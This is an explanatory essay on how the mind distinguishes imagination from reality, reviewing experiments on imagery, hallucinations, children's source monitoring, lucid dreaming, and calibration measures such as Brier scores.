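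Perky's result looks like good evidence for Hume's view that seeing and imagining differ only in degree, but Sydney Segal's experiments in the 1960s suggest another explanation. When Segal tried to repeat Perky's experiment, her participants simply saw the patches, and she got Perky's result only after making them relax. She also projected things that people were not imagining. Several participants who were picturing the New York skyline missed a projected tomato and reported New York at sunset. Segal concluded that imagining makes people worse at seeing, so a patch they could normally see became too faint to notice but still influenced what they imagined. If she was right, Perky's participants didn't mistake a conscious perception for an image, because they didn't consciously perceive the patch.

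Hopkins, in *What Perky Did Not Show*, argues that the result would be unsurprising even if Perky's participants did see the patches. Perky showed them a crude picture of a tomato, not a real one. Someone looking at a picture of a tomato is aware of a tomato without having the impression that one is in front of them, and so is someone visualising a tomato. One participant said that the object seemed flat at first, "as if painted". Nanay, in *The philosophical implications of the Perky experiments*, replies that this argument fails even on Hopkins's own account of pictures. Hopkins may be right that people would be less likely to confuse a mental image with a real tomato than with a picture of one. But if Perky's participants saw the patches, they were still wrong about where their experience of a tomato came from, and Segal's objection is the more serious one.

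### How people judge memories

Perky's participants judged an experience while they were having it, but in 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye asked how people judge the origin of a memory. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* summarises the theory that Johnson and her colleagues developed, in which people work out a memory's source from its contents because memories have no label that gives it. Sensory detail and a setting suggest that the event happened, while traces of mental effort suggest that the person imagined it. For example, someone who remembers the cold handle and the click of the key will conclude that they locked the door, but someone who remembers only going through a list of things to do before leaving may suspect that they just thought about locking it.

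*Perceptual reality monitoring* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) describes an experiment in which Johnson and colleagues gave people some words, had them think of others, and later asked which words were their own. Participants were more likely to say a word had come from the experimenter if they had thought of it easily, for instance because they had been given its first letter. They were better at recognising words that had taken more work. Other studies have found that people who imagine something more vividly are more likely to remember it later as real.

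Similar cues might help people judge what they are experiencing now. The brain might discount whatever the person intended to imagine, or it might go by the strength of the experience, since mental images are usually fainter than perceptions. These ideas make opposite predictions about someone imagining a thing that is also faintly visible. If the brain discounts what the person intended to imagine, they should be more likely to dismiss the real thing as imagined, as Perky's participants seemed to. If it goes by strength, the mental image should add to the perception and make the thing seem more real.

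### Imagining stripes in noise

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested these predictions online. Participants watched flickering noise, imagined stripes tilted to the left or the right, and rated how vivid the stripes were from 1 to 5. They did this ten times. On the tenth, real stripes gradually emerged from the noise until they were barely visible, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or the opposite way. The researchers then asked participants whether there had been real stripes on the screen or whether they had only imagined them. They showed each participant real stripes only once, because people who learn that real patterns sometimes appear will start looking for them.

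They recruited 400 people and analysed the answers of 272. Most of those left out had later done badly at telling the two tilts apart when the grating was equally faint. When the real grating matched the imagined one, 41% of people called it real, compared with 25% when it didn't match. Imagining a matching grating therefore made people more likely to accept the real one, the opposite of what Perky's result would suggest. In the matching group, people who called the grating real rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid than those who didn't (3.12 on average, against 2.16).

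These results call for some caution, partly because the researchers left out 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. In the group whose gratings did not match what they imagined, the wrong tilt was the imagined one, so the 25% excludes people in that group who mistook their own image for a grating. Some people may also have answered "yes" and reported whatever tilt was already on their minds, which would raise the 41%. And participants could have mistakenly rated the vividness of the real grating instead of their imagery.

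A second experiment, with 339 people, ruled out this last possibility by never showing a grating. About 12% said there had been one, and they rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid than the other participants did (2.80 against 2.29). They had also given higher ratings on the earlier trials, before anyone asked whether a grating was real. This makes it less likely that they called their imagery vivid only because they had decided it was real, although some people may give generous answers to every question.

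In the experiment with real gratings, most people in both groups wrongly said they had only imagined the grating. So people do make the mistake Perky reported, even if imagining didn't cause it here. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that her result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or that people in 1910, who rarely saw projected images, needed a stronger experience to believe something was on the wall.

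### The threshold model

Dijkstra and Fleming propose that the brain adds imagery and perception into a single signal and treats the result as real if it reaches a certain strength, called the criterion.

Suppose that a woman's signal averages 1.0 when she imagines a grating and 2.0 when she sees a faint one, and that her criterion for calling a grating real is 1.5. (These numbers are invented.) The signal varies from one occasion to the next, and we can assume that it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. When she imagines a grating, the criterion is 0.5 standard deviations above the average, so the signal will exceed it 31% of the time, and she will call those gratings real. When she sees a faint grating, the criterion is 0.5 standard deviations below the average, so she will call 69% of them real.

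If her imagery becomes more vivid and averages 1.4, she will call 46% of her imagined gratings real. But she would make as many false reports if her imagery stayed at 1.0 and her criterion fell to 1.1.

| | Average for imagery | Criterion | Imagined gratings called real | Faint real gratings called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 1.5 | 31% | 69% |
| More vivid imagery | 1.4 | 1.5 | 46% | 69% |
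| Lower criterion | 1.0 | 1.1 | 46% | 82% |

Sensitivity is how well the signal separates the two cases, and we measure it by the distance between their averages in spreads:

sensitivity = (average for real gratings − average for imagined gratings) / spread

The woman's sensitivity (d′), which measures how well she can tell perceptions from images, starts at (2.0 − 1.0) / 1 = 1.0. More vivid imagery reduces it to 0.6 because her images are now more like her perceptions. Lowering the criterion leaves it at 1.0 and only makes her readier to answer "real". So to tell why someone makes many false reports, we also need to know how often they recognise real things.

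Even that isn't always enough. Suppose the woman imagines a grating while looking for one with the same tilt, and this adds 0.4 to her signal whether or not a grating is there. Her "real" answers will increase exactly as they would if her criterion had dropped by 0.4. In Dijkstra and Fleming's first experiment, the difference between 25% and 41% corresponds to a shift of about 0.45 spreads. Imagining could have produced this shift by strengthening the signal or by lowering the criterion. The vividness ratings favour a stronger signal, because a lower criterion alone would not make anything look more vivid.

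The model also can't use the same criterion for everyone. In the matching group of that experiment, people who missed the real grating had reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials than people who recognised it (2.48 against 2.11). If everyone used the same criterion, people with more vivid imagery should have been more likely to call the grating real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to choose a good criterion, which raises the question of how people acquire one at all.

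### The fusiform gyrus

A brain scan might show whether imagining strengthens the signal. In a 2025 study in Neuron, Dijkstra and colleagues scanned people while they looked for a faint pattern in noise and imagined either the same pattern or a different one. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails* reports that the study had 26 participants and that the pattern was present half the time. When people vividly imagined the pattern they were looking for, they were more likely to say they saw it, even when it wasn't there.

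The researchers found that these judgements followed activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain. This activity reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception. When it was high, people tended to say that the pattern was real, whether it was or not, and its variation from trial to trial predicted when they would confuse imagery with perception. The fusiform gyrus also interacted with a network at the front of the brain whose activity reflected the yes-or-no answer. This network included the anterior insula, which became more active along with the fusiform gyrus when people said that a pattern was real.

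These results fit the idea that one part of the brain supplies a signal and another compares it with a criterion, but they do not show that activity in the fusiform gyrus causes the judgement. Deciding that a pattern is there might itself increase activity in visual areas, or greater attention on some trials might affect both the activity and the answer. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that Dijkstra plans to test for a causal role by stimulating the fusiform gyrus to see whether things then seem more or less real, though she expects the experiment to be technically very difficult.

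The participants in this study also knew that real patterns would appear, which Dijkstra and Fleming were careful not to tell their online participants. The two studies are more convincing together than either is alone, because the online study shows that unsuspecting people make these mistakes and the scans show brain activity that accompanies them.

### Vividness or a separate signal

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau thinks instead that the brain has a dedicated signal for whether its sensory activity reflects the outside world, and that this signal is separate from how vivid the experience is. On his view, a mental image could be as vivid as a perception and still seem imagined. If vividness decides the matter, a vivid enough image must seem real.

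People with hyperphantasia have extremely vivid mental images but still experience them as imagined, which seems to support Lau's view. Very faint things that people see, such as a dim star, can also seem real. But researchers learn how vivid someone's images are mostly by asking, and people may overestimate the detail in their images, as Schwitzgebel's example of the Taj Mahal suggested. Someone who says an image is as clear as seeing may therefore have a much weaker one.

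Wadia found that the neurons that reactivated when objects were imagined did so about as strongly as when the objects were seen, but most of the neurons that had responded to the objects did not reactivate. If 40 out of 100 neurons become active again at full strength, total activity is only 40% of what it was, so the finding need not count against vividness as the main cue. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, note that a computer program could distinguish seen from imagined objects using only a few of the recorded neurons, but that it is unclear what information the program used. The brain may not use the same information.

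The study of the fusiform gyrus does not settle the disagreement either. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe it as showing that higher brain regions monitor specific signals in the fusiform gyrus. Both sides can accept this, since they agree that something evaluates sensory activity and disagree about whether it relies mainly on the strength of that activity.

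Supporters of the rival theories are now working together on tests. *How does your brain know what's real?* (Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, reanalysed two existing sets of brain scans of people seeing and imagining objects. It looked for areas where activity differed between seeing and imagining regardless of the object, and found candidates in the frontal and parietal lobes and in a visual area on the left side. Lau's signal may be in these areas. But an area could also show such a difference because mental images are weaker than perceptions, or because imagining takes more effort. A better test would be to compare mental images and perceptions that are equally vivid and check whether activity in these areas still predicts which ones people call real. The poster presents its results as preparation for a test of this kind.

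Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea no longer think that strength or control alone can separate every case. Control fails because some images are intrusive, and because we also have some control over what we see, by choosing what to attend to. They propose that the brain weighs several cues and adjusts to the situation. *Imagery*, a review from April 2026, uses "strength" for any combination of vividness, plausibility, controllability and other properties that help to distinguish images from reality. That definition makes it almost trivially true that strength distinguishes them, so asking about vividness in particular is more useful. The experiments give good evidence that vividness affects the judgement, but not that it is the only cue or that Lau's separate signal does not exist.

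### From faint stripes to hallucinations

If the threshold model is right, a person might hallucinate because their images are too strong or because their criterion is too low. Dijkstra told Scientific American that a badly set criterion may be involved in schizophrenia, since researchers have linked that disorder to abnormalities in the prefrontal cortex and anterior insula. As for strong images, the 2022 review by Dijkstra and colleagues cites studies in which people with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease were more likely to have visual hallucinations if their imagery was more vivid.

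In a 2016 study, healthy people listened for sentences hidden in noise while silently saying the same words to themselves. Those more prone to hallucinations were more likely to report a voice, whether or not there was one. A low criterion for reporting a voice would have this effect, and so would an inner voice strong enough to add to whatever they heard. A loss of sensitivity alone would not, because it would not lead people to report more of the voices that were really there.

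Still, saying "yes" to a barely visible grating is very different from seeing a carriage in the living room. The participants had imagined the stripes on purpose, and some may only have been guessing. Their confidence does not help much here, according to Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming's (2024) study of such errors, *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*. A full hallucination is usually involuntary, and it may be detailed and last for minutes. A low criterion might explain why someone accepts a faint signal as real, but not why their brain produces a detailed carriage.

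The model also doesn't easily explain the case of Charles Lullin, who saw detailed figures but knew they weren't there. If the criterion determines what a person believes, his figures didn't reach it, even though they were vivid. His criterion may have been higher for carriages indoors, much as Dijkstra thinks even a very vivid pink elephant would probably not seem real, because there are no pink elephants. But if the criterion determines only how real something looks, we still need to explain why he believed the figures weren't there.

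The experiments probably tell us more about the medical interns and their phones. A phantom buzz is faint and brief, like the gratings. An intern who expects a call may imagine the buzz more strongly, need less evidence to decide that the phone buzzed, or both. Researchers can't tell which by counting false buzzes alone. They would also need to know how often the interns noticed real buzzes, and to measure separately how strong the imagined ones were.

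## Is the ability to tell real from unreal learned?

No baby knows what a vibrating phone feels like, so the interns must have learned something before they could mistake anything for one. It is less obvious what they learned. Consider again the person who wonders whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it. They might use a rule like this one, in which the weights w determine how much each feature of the memory counts:

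evidence that it happened = w₁ × sensory detail + w₂ × clarity of the setting − w₃ × traces of mental effort

If the weighted total of the cues is above a person's criterion, they conclude that they locked the door. Experience might teach them which features to use as cues, how much weight to give each, or where to set the criterion. Better cues or weights would make them better at telling real from unreal, whereas moving the criterion would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Some of this might also be present from birth.

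### What children confuse

If people learn the rule, children should be worse than adults at telling real from unreal. Foley and Johnson (1985), in *Confusions between memories for performed and imagined actions*, found this for only some judgements. Children of six and nine were as good as adults at remembering whether they or somebody else had performed an action, but they had particular trouble telling what they had done from what they had imagined doing.

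The reason may be that the second pair of memories is more alike. A girl's memory of imagining that she waved has more in common with a memory of waving than with a memory of watching her brother wave. An experiment in *Developmental changes in memory source monitoring* (Lindsay, Johnson and Kwon, 1991) fits this explanation. Four-year-olds were worse than older children and adults at remembering which of two similar women had told them a story, but just as good when the storytellers were a man and a woman.

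The age at which children catch up with adults also depends on the task. In *The role of imagery in the development of reality monitoring*, Harris asked people to distinguish their intentions from their actions, and found that six-year-olds did about as well as adults while four-year-olds did much worse. In *Are there developmental differences in reality-monitoring?* (Johnson, Raye and colleagues, 1979), children aged 8, 10 and 12 and college students saw pictures up to three times, imagined some of them in between, and then judged how often they had seen each one. Imagining the pictures affected the judgements at every age, and if anything it affected the students' judgements slightly more.

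An improvement with age need not come from learning. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* describes a drastic improvement between the ages of three and eight, and notes that its causes are unclear. Over the same years, children also get better at controlling their attention and remembering details. A child who judged by the same rule as before, but from more detailed memories, would make fewer mistakes.

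Teaching children tests this more directly. In *Source-Monitoring Training Facilitates Preschoolers' Eyewitness Memory Performance*, Thierry and Spence (2002) had 36 three- and four-year-olds watch a woman do some experiments live and others on video. A few days later, 16 of the children practised on a puppet show, also shown partly live and partly on video. An experimenter asked whether they had seen the puppet do something live or on video, corrected their mistakes, and taught them to spot trick questions that named the wrong source. The other 20 practised spotting mistakes about what the puppet had done.

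All the children then answered questions about where they had seen Mrs Science's experiments. The trained group got 67.6% of the yes-or-no questions right. The other children got 41.4% right, which was no better than guessing. The trained children were better both at rejecting the wrong source and at accepting the right one, so they had not simply become more likely to say no.

They probably didn't learn a new cue, though, because most of them needed only one practice question before they could spot four tricks in a row. Thierry and Spence think that children of this age can already keep track of sources when trained to, but don't do so on their own. The training made no difference when the mistake was built into the question, and about a quarter of the answers in each group were right. One such question asked how big the fish were that Mrs Science had picked up with a magnet, when she had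 used the magnet for something else. The video and the live show were both outside the child's mind, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about telling real events from imagined ones.

### The sponge that looks like a rock

Children also have to deal with things that are not what they look like. The psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues showed children objects such as a sponge that looked like a rock, and asked what each looked like and what it really was. In a similar task, the experimenter pours milk into a glass wrapped in a red filter and asks whether the milk looks red or white, then what colour it "really and truly" is.

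*What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* reports results for four tasks of this kind together with four false-belief tasks, such as predicting where a boy will look for a puppy when he is wrong about where it is. To pass, a child had to score better than chance across all eight.

| Age | Passed, out of 16 | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 94% |
| Four | 7 | 56% |
| Five | 12 | 25% |

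This is a large change in two years, but some of the children may have failed because of the puppy rather than the milk. Michael Siegal had another objection, which *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults* explains. The two questions sound so similar that a young child may not realise they call for different answers. If he is right, a three-year-old could know that the sponge is a sponge and still fail. The tasks show when children can say how appearance differs from reality, but children may be able to act on the difference long before then.

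A little evidence suggests that the weight people give to each cue also changes with age. In *What makes an act a pretense one*, five-year-olds and adults both judged whether people were pretending by comparing their behaviour with the real thing. The children relied more on odd content than on behaviour, whereas adults used behaviour, especially movement, when they had no content to go on. But these judgements were about other people's pretending, and people may use quite different cues to recognise their own imaginings.

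### Learning to hear an absent tone

Adults can also learn to perceive things that aren't there. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* credits the method to Ellson, who in the 1940s repeatedly presented people with two things together until one alone made them perceive the other. Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett revived it in a 2017 experiment, and *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the task. Participants sit through 12 blocks of 30 trials. On each trial they see a checkerboard, with either a very faint tone or no tone, and press a button to report whether they heard one. The surer they are, the longer they hold the button down. As the blocks go on, more of the trials are silent.

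All the participants confidently reported some tones that were not there. People with a history of serious hallucinations did so much more often.

Hearing absent tones need not mean that learning has gone wrong. Suppose that a woman's auditory signal averages 0 in silence and 2 when there is a tone, with a spread of 1. (These numbers are invented, like those for the gratings.) If tones and silence are equally common, she will make the fewest mistakes with a criterion of 1, halfway between the averages. Otherwise the best criterion is

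criterion = midpoint + (spread² / distance between averages) × ln(probability of silence / probability of a tone)

When three quarters of the checkerboards come with a tone, this gives 1 + ½ × ln(1/3), or about 0.45.

| How often there is a tone | Criterion | False reports in silence | Tones she detects | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Three quarters of the time | 0.45 | 33% | 94% | 87% |
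| A quarter, old criterion | 0.45 | 33% | 94% | 74% |
| A quarter, new criterion | 1.55 | 6% | 67% | 87% |

When the listener lowers her criterion, she hears something on twice the proportion of silent trials, but she is still more accurate overall. The lower criterion becomes a problem only if tones get rarer and she doesn't raise it again. Powers and his colleagues fitted a mathematical model to their participants' answers and concluded that people with hallucinations gave too much weight to what they already believed, compared with what they heard.

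As with the imagined gratings, we can't tell from their answers alone whether the expectation lowered their criterion or added to the signal. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* also notes that there are explanations other than strong expectations. And even if everyone learned to expect the tone, the people with hallucinations may have differed from the others before the experiment. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* mentions studies in which hallucination-prone people seemed to generally expect to hear speech in noise, and were not especially sensitive to what the experimenter had taught them to expect.

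Some false perceptions may not come from specific expectations. According to *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers*, a study of the early visual cortex, people might see a grating that isn't there because of stray activity travelling up from the senses. But the participants expected a grating of some kind on every trial, so expectation could still have contributed.

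### Confident mice

In 2021, Katharina Schmack and her colleagues published a way to study such errors in mice. The mice listened for a tone in noise, reported whether they had heard one, and then waited for a reward. A mouse that waited a long time was presumably confident of its answer. The researchers called a report "hallucination-like" if the mouse was confident it had heard a tone when none had been played.

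In a summary in *Antibody-mediated autoimmunity in symptom-based disorders*, Schmack says that mice occasionally make such false reports without any drug, and that they made more of them after a dose of ketamine, which can cause psychosis-like experiences in people. The false reports were associated with activity in circuits that depend on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and the antipsychotic drug haloperidol abolished the reports. *Dynamic predictive templates in perception* reviews work in which making a signal more likely also produced false reports, as did dopamine. So in mice, learned expectations and dopamine have similar effects on this kind of error.

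Dopamine may carry the expectation, but the drugs could also act on something else, such as the strength of the sensory signal. The effect also may not occur in people. Researchers predicted that healthy volunteers would see more objects in pictures of pure noise after taking L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine. *Pharmacological Enhancement of Dopamine Neurotransmission Does Not Affect Illusory Pattern Perception* reports no such increase. A change in one circuit might still produce the effect even if raising dopamine throughout the brain does not, and people looking for patterns may differ from mice listening for tones. In people, the evidence that learned expectations cause false perceptions is currently much better than the evidence that dopamine does.

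### Learning to notice a dream

Dreams are a harder test, because most dreamers don't suspect that they are dreaming. In a lucid dream, the person knows. According to *Wake Up, Work on Dreams, Back to Bed and Lucid Dream*, about half of people have had at least one lucid dream and a fifth have one every month, but only 1% have them several times a week.

People can train to have lucid dreams more often. In one popular technique, known as MILD, a person who wakes during the night rehearses the intention to recognise their next dream as a dream. It works best when the person sleeps for several hours, gets up for a while and goes back to bed. Erlacher, Furrer and colleagues (2022) report in *Combining Wake-Up-Back-to-Bed with Cognitive Induction Techniques* that half the participants in one of their earlier studies had a lucid dream in a single night at the laboratory when they combined MILD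 with this sleep schedule.

This is an impressive rate, but one night leaves little time to learn anything. Waking people up and sending them back to bed may explain much of the success, by making them more alert in the dreams that followed. In *Findings From the International Lucid Dream Induction Study*, Adventure-Heart (2020) followed 355 people at home who recorded their dreams for a week and then practised the techniques for another week. MILD worked about as well as paying attention to each of the senses in turn, and combining the two worked no better. People did best if they already remembered their dreams well and fell asleep within ten minutes of practising. All the participants volunteered because they were interested in lucid dreaming, so other people might do worse.

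Even when the training works, it probably doesn't teach anyone a new way to tell what is real. The test of rereading a line of print is easy to explain to someone who is awake. In the dream they only have to think of using it, and this is what they practice. The preschoolers who needed one practice question also seem to have had a way to tell the difference but didn't think to use it.

### Gershman's judge

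In *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019), Samuel Gershman proposes that the brain trains the mechanism it uses to judge what is real. He takes the idea from a machine learning method that uses two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator produces simulated data, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of simulated and real pictures and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, so both improve.

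In Gershman's version, the visual system includes a generator, and a region at the front of the brain acts as the discriminator. We experience seeing whatever the discriminator accepts as real. In his example, someone looking at bathroom wallpaper seems to see its pattern even at the edge of their vision, where the eye picks up little detail. They may be just as sure that the paper continues behind them, but they don't seem to see it there. Gershman suggests that the brain simulates the edge of vision well enough for the discriminator to accept it, but not the wall behind the person. If so, how real something seems is different from how strongly a person believes in it, as it was for Lullin and his carriages.

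Some simple arithmetic shows what such a judge could learn. If real and simulated inputs are equally common, the best estimate of the probability that an input with feature x is real is

P(real | x) = r(x) / (r(x) + s(x))

where r(x) is how often real inputs have the feature and s(x) is how often simulated ones do. If 90% of real inputs and 30% of simulated ones have sharp edges, an input with sharp edges has a 90 / (90 + 30) = 75% chance of being real. The judge could learn this weight from examples, and likewise for traces of mental effort or any other cue.

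But the generator also learns. Once 90% of its own outputs have sharp edges, the probability falls to 50% and the cue is useless. *Beyond the reducing valve* notes that when training of this kind is complete, the discriminator can no longer tell real from simulated. Yet people can easily tell a cup from an imagined face. Gershman's account therefore works only if the generator remains imperfect or the discriminator uses something the generator can't imitate. Mental effort is a good candidate, since imagining a face more realistically takes no less effort.

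The brain would also need to know which examples were real. In machine learning, the programmer knows which pictures came from a camera, but a brain would need its own record of which activity came from the senses. If that record were perfect, the brain would hardly need to train a judge. Gershman accepts that nobody has yet worked out how neurons could do the training, and he calls his discussion "rampantly speculative".

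Gershman's theory does make testable predictions. If a person's judge is faulty, their brain should treat some imagined things as real data and learn the wrong regularities from them. Gershman suggests looking for this in people with schizophrenia or damage to the front of the brain. If they learned regularities as well as anyone else, that would count against the theory.

A large study already provides some evidence against Gershman's theory. He cites evidence that healthy people with psychotic-like traits show less activity in the supposed judge when they try to remember whether they saw or imagined something, so we would expect people who hallucinate more to be worse at this sort of task. *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* tested 1,375 people on whether they had heard or imagined various words. How many imagined words they remembered as heard had no relation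 to how many hallucinatory experiences they reported (the correlation was 0.02). Gershman could say that separate judges handle memories and present experience, but his theory was attractive partly because it used the same one for both.

### What comes built in

The brain has one way of recognising its own contributions to experience without first learning to judge what is real. Someone who presses gently on the corner of one eye sees the room jump, but the room appears still when they look around normally. The usual explanation is that when the brain moves the eye, it also sends a copy of the command to areas that process vision, which then allow for the movement. A push from a finger produces no such copy. The same mechanism probably explains why people can't tickle themselves.

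Much simpler animals also have this ability. When a cricket sings, a neuron damps its hearing at the right moments. Without this, the cricket would deafen itself, and it is hard to believe that each cricket has to learn it. Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos reported in 1997 that babies less than a day old turned towards another person's finger touching their cheek more often than towards their own hand. Babies touch their faces in the womb, so practice may contribute to this ability, but it can't depend on being told which touches are their own.

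Built-in signals can still be adjustable. Some African fish sense their surroundings with weak electric pulses, and cancel out part of what they feel from their own. Curtis Bell gave such fish an artificial electrical stimulus each time they issued the command for a pulse. Within minutes, the cells that process these sensations had adjusted to cancel the new stimulus as well. The fish already had the copy of the command, and learned only what to subtract when it arrived. Something similar seems to happen in people, whose own touch becomes more ticklish when a machine delays it by a fraction of a second.

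Imagining a face doesn't move any muscles, so people can't use a copy of a movement command to tell that they imagined it. Some psychologists think that a related signal marks silent speech as one's own, which would help explain how a failure could make a thought seem like someone else's voice. There is less reason to think that mental images carry such a signal. The traces of effort that Johnson described might mark them as imagined instead, but it isn't clear whether people are born treating effort as a sign of imagining or learn to.

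The evidence for learning is therefore strongest for the criterion, or at least for expectations that have the same effect as moving it. A few hundred trials with a checkerboard are enough to change what people report hearing. Training can also get children and dreamers to use cues they would otherwise neglect. There is much less evidence that people learn the weights, and none of these studies shows anyone acquiring the basic distinction between real and imagined from nothing.

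A learned criterion also doesn't have to be accurate. Learning might adjust it to how serious each kind of mistake is, as well as to how often things happen. For an intern on duty, missing a call is far worse than checking the phone needlessly. That would explain why phantom vibrations became more common during the internship and less common within two weeks of its end. To become better calibrated, and not just more cautious about missing calls, the interns would need ongoing feedback they could trust about when they had been wrong.

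## Can a mind check the accuracy of its own reality testing?

A person can be perfectly calibrated about whether her experiences are real without being able to tell which ones are. Suppose two people, A and B, each judge 100 experiences, of which 80 are real. A says every time that she is 80% sure the experience is real. B says 95% for 80 of them, of which 76 are real, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 are real. Both are perfectly calibrated, because the share of experiences that are real matches their stated confidence at every level they use. But only B's ratings help identify the 20 experiences that aren't real, since 16 of them are among those B rated at 20%.

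The Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts, reflects this difference. Let c be a judge's confidence that an experience is real, and let o be 1 if it is real and 0 if it isn't.

Brier score = average of (c − o)²

Lower scores are better. A is off by 0.2 on 80 experiences and by 0.8 on 20, so she scores (80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.16. The same calculation for B gives 0.07.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) explains that the score has two parts. Among all the experiences to which a judge gave the same confidence, f is the fraction that were real.

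calibration score = average of (c − f)²

refinement score = average of (o − f)²

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is zero when the confidence stated for each group of experiences equals the fraction of that group that was real. The refinement score depends only on how the judge sorted the experiences into groups, and it is low when each group is nearly all real or nearly all unreal. If a third judge, C, sorts the experiences exactly as B does but says 70% and 40% instead of 95% and 20%, C has the same refinement score as B, and only their calibration scores can differ.

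| Judge | Confidence | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% or 20% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.875 |
| C | 70% or 40% | 0.058 | 0.07 | 0.128 | 0.875 |

C is badly calibrated but still does better than A. Once C knows how often each of her two answers is right, she can easily correct her calibration by saying 95% whenever she would have said 70%. Foster and Hart prove that a judge can make this correction as she goes along, by replacing each confidence level with the share of earlier experiences at that level that were real. This correction would not help A, who put every experience in one group.

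The last column measures discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to real experiences than to unreal ones. We can count B as answering "real" only when her confidence is above a chosen criterion. With a criterion of 50%, she accepts 95% of the real experiences and 20% of the unreal ones. Plotting these two rates against each other for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen real experience received more confidence than a randomly chosen unreal one, counting ties as half. For B this is 0.76 + 0.23 / 2 = 0.875. For A every pair is a tie, so her area is 0.5, the same as guessing. C has the same area as B because she ranks the experiences in the same order.

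Telling real from unreal and knowing when one has got it wrong are somewhat different abilities. Psychologists call the second metacognition, which Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe as recognising one's own successful cognitive processing. It can be measured with a "type 2" ROC curve, which compares a person's confidence in her correct answers with her confidence in her mistakes. According to *Measuring metacognitive performance*, a general preference for high or low confidence doesn't affect the area under this curve. Suppose B answers "real" when she thinks an experience is 95% likely to be real and "unreal" when she thinks it is 20% likely, and she is right 92 times out of 100. She is 95% sure of her answer in 76 of those 92 cases, but also in 4 of her 8 mistakes, which gives a type 2 area of about 0.66. So B is good at reality testing but much less good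 at noticing when it has failed.

### Calibration without understanding

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, studied a game in which a forecaster gives the chance of rain each day and Nature chooses the weather. If the forecaster can't randomise, Nature can always make her badly calibrated, for instance by sending rain exactly when she gives it a chance below 50%. But they proved that if she chooses her forecasts partly at random, and Nature can't see the outcome of the random choice in advance, she can guarantee being as well calibrated as she likes in the long run, whatever the weather.

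*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a simple way to stay calibrated. For each forecast she uses, the forecaster tracks the gap between the number of rainy days and the number she expected. Suppose she has said 40% on ten days and it rained on six. She expected four, so the gap is +2. She has also said 50% on twenty days and it rained on nine, which is a gap of −1. Today she says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would make her record worse if she says 40% and better if she says 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. Because she chooses the forecast with the bigger gap half as often, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains. She can do this every day, because if no forecast has a gap of exactly zero, there are always two neighbouring forecasts with gaps in opposite directions.

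The forecaster never looks at the sky and only balances her past errors, which is why Foster and Hart call "forecasting" a misnomer and suggest "backcasting". A person could treat her own experiences the same way, stating a confidence that each one was real without considering what it was like. She would become calibrated even if Descartes's demon were choosing which experiences to fake, as long as the demon truthfully told her afterwards which ones were fake.

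Good calibration is therefore not enough to show that someone knows anything about what she is judging, but it is still useful. A traveller who hears a calibrated forecast in a strange city can decide to carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, without learning what the local forecasters mean by "20%". Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration is equivalent to having no regret in the long run when acting on the forecasts. This means that the traveller could not have done better by choosing some other action on all the days with the same forecast, though a forecaster who sorted the days more finely could have helped her do better.

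Foster and Hart recommend using the Brier score instead to identify experts. It works well for comparing A with B, but if we have only one judge, we also need to know what score to expect from someone who knows everything there is to know. Nobody can score better than 0.25 in the long run on a fair coin, but the same score would be terrible for predicting sunrises. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) reports a general result by Alvaro Sandroni about tests for knowledge. If a test always ends after a finite time and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it too.

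This result shows what is possible in principle, but passing may require an enormous amount of calculation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if they could factor large numbers efficiently, which mathematicians doubt anyone can do. A person who is well calibrated and sorts her experiences well is much more likely to be noticing something about those experiences than running Sandroni's procedure in her head.

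### Who keeps the score

The discussion so far assumes that someone, such as an experimenter, tells people the right answers. Outside the laboratory, people have to check one experience against another, which may also be wrong.

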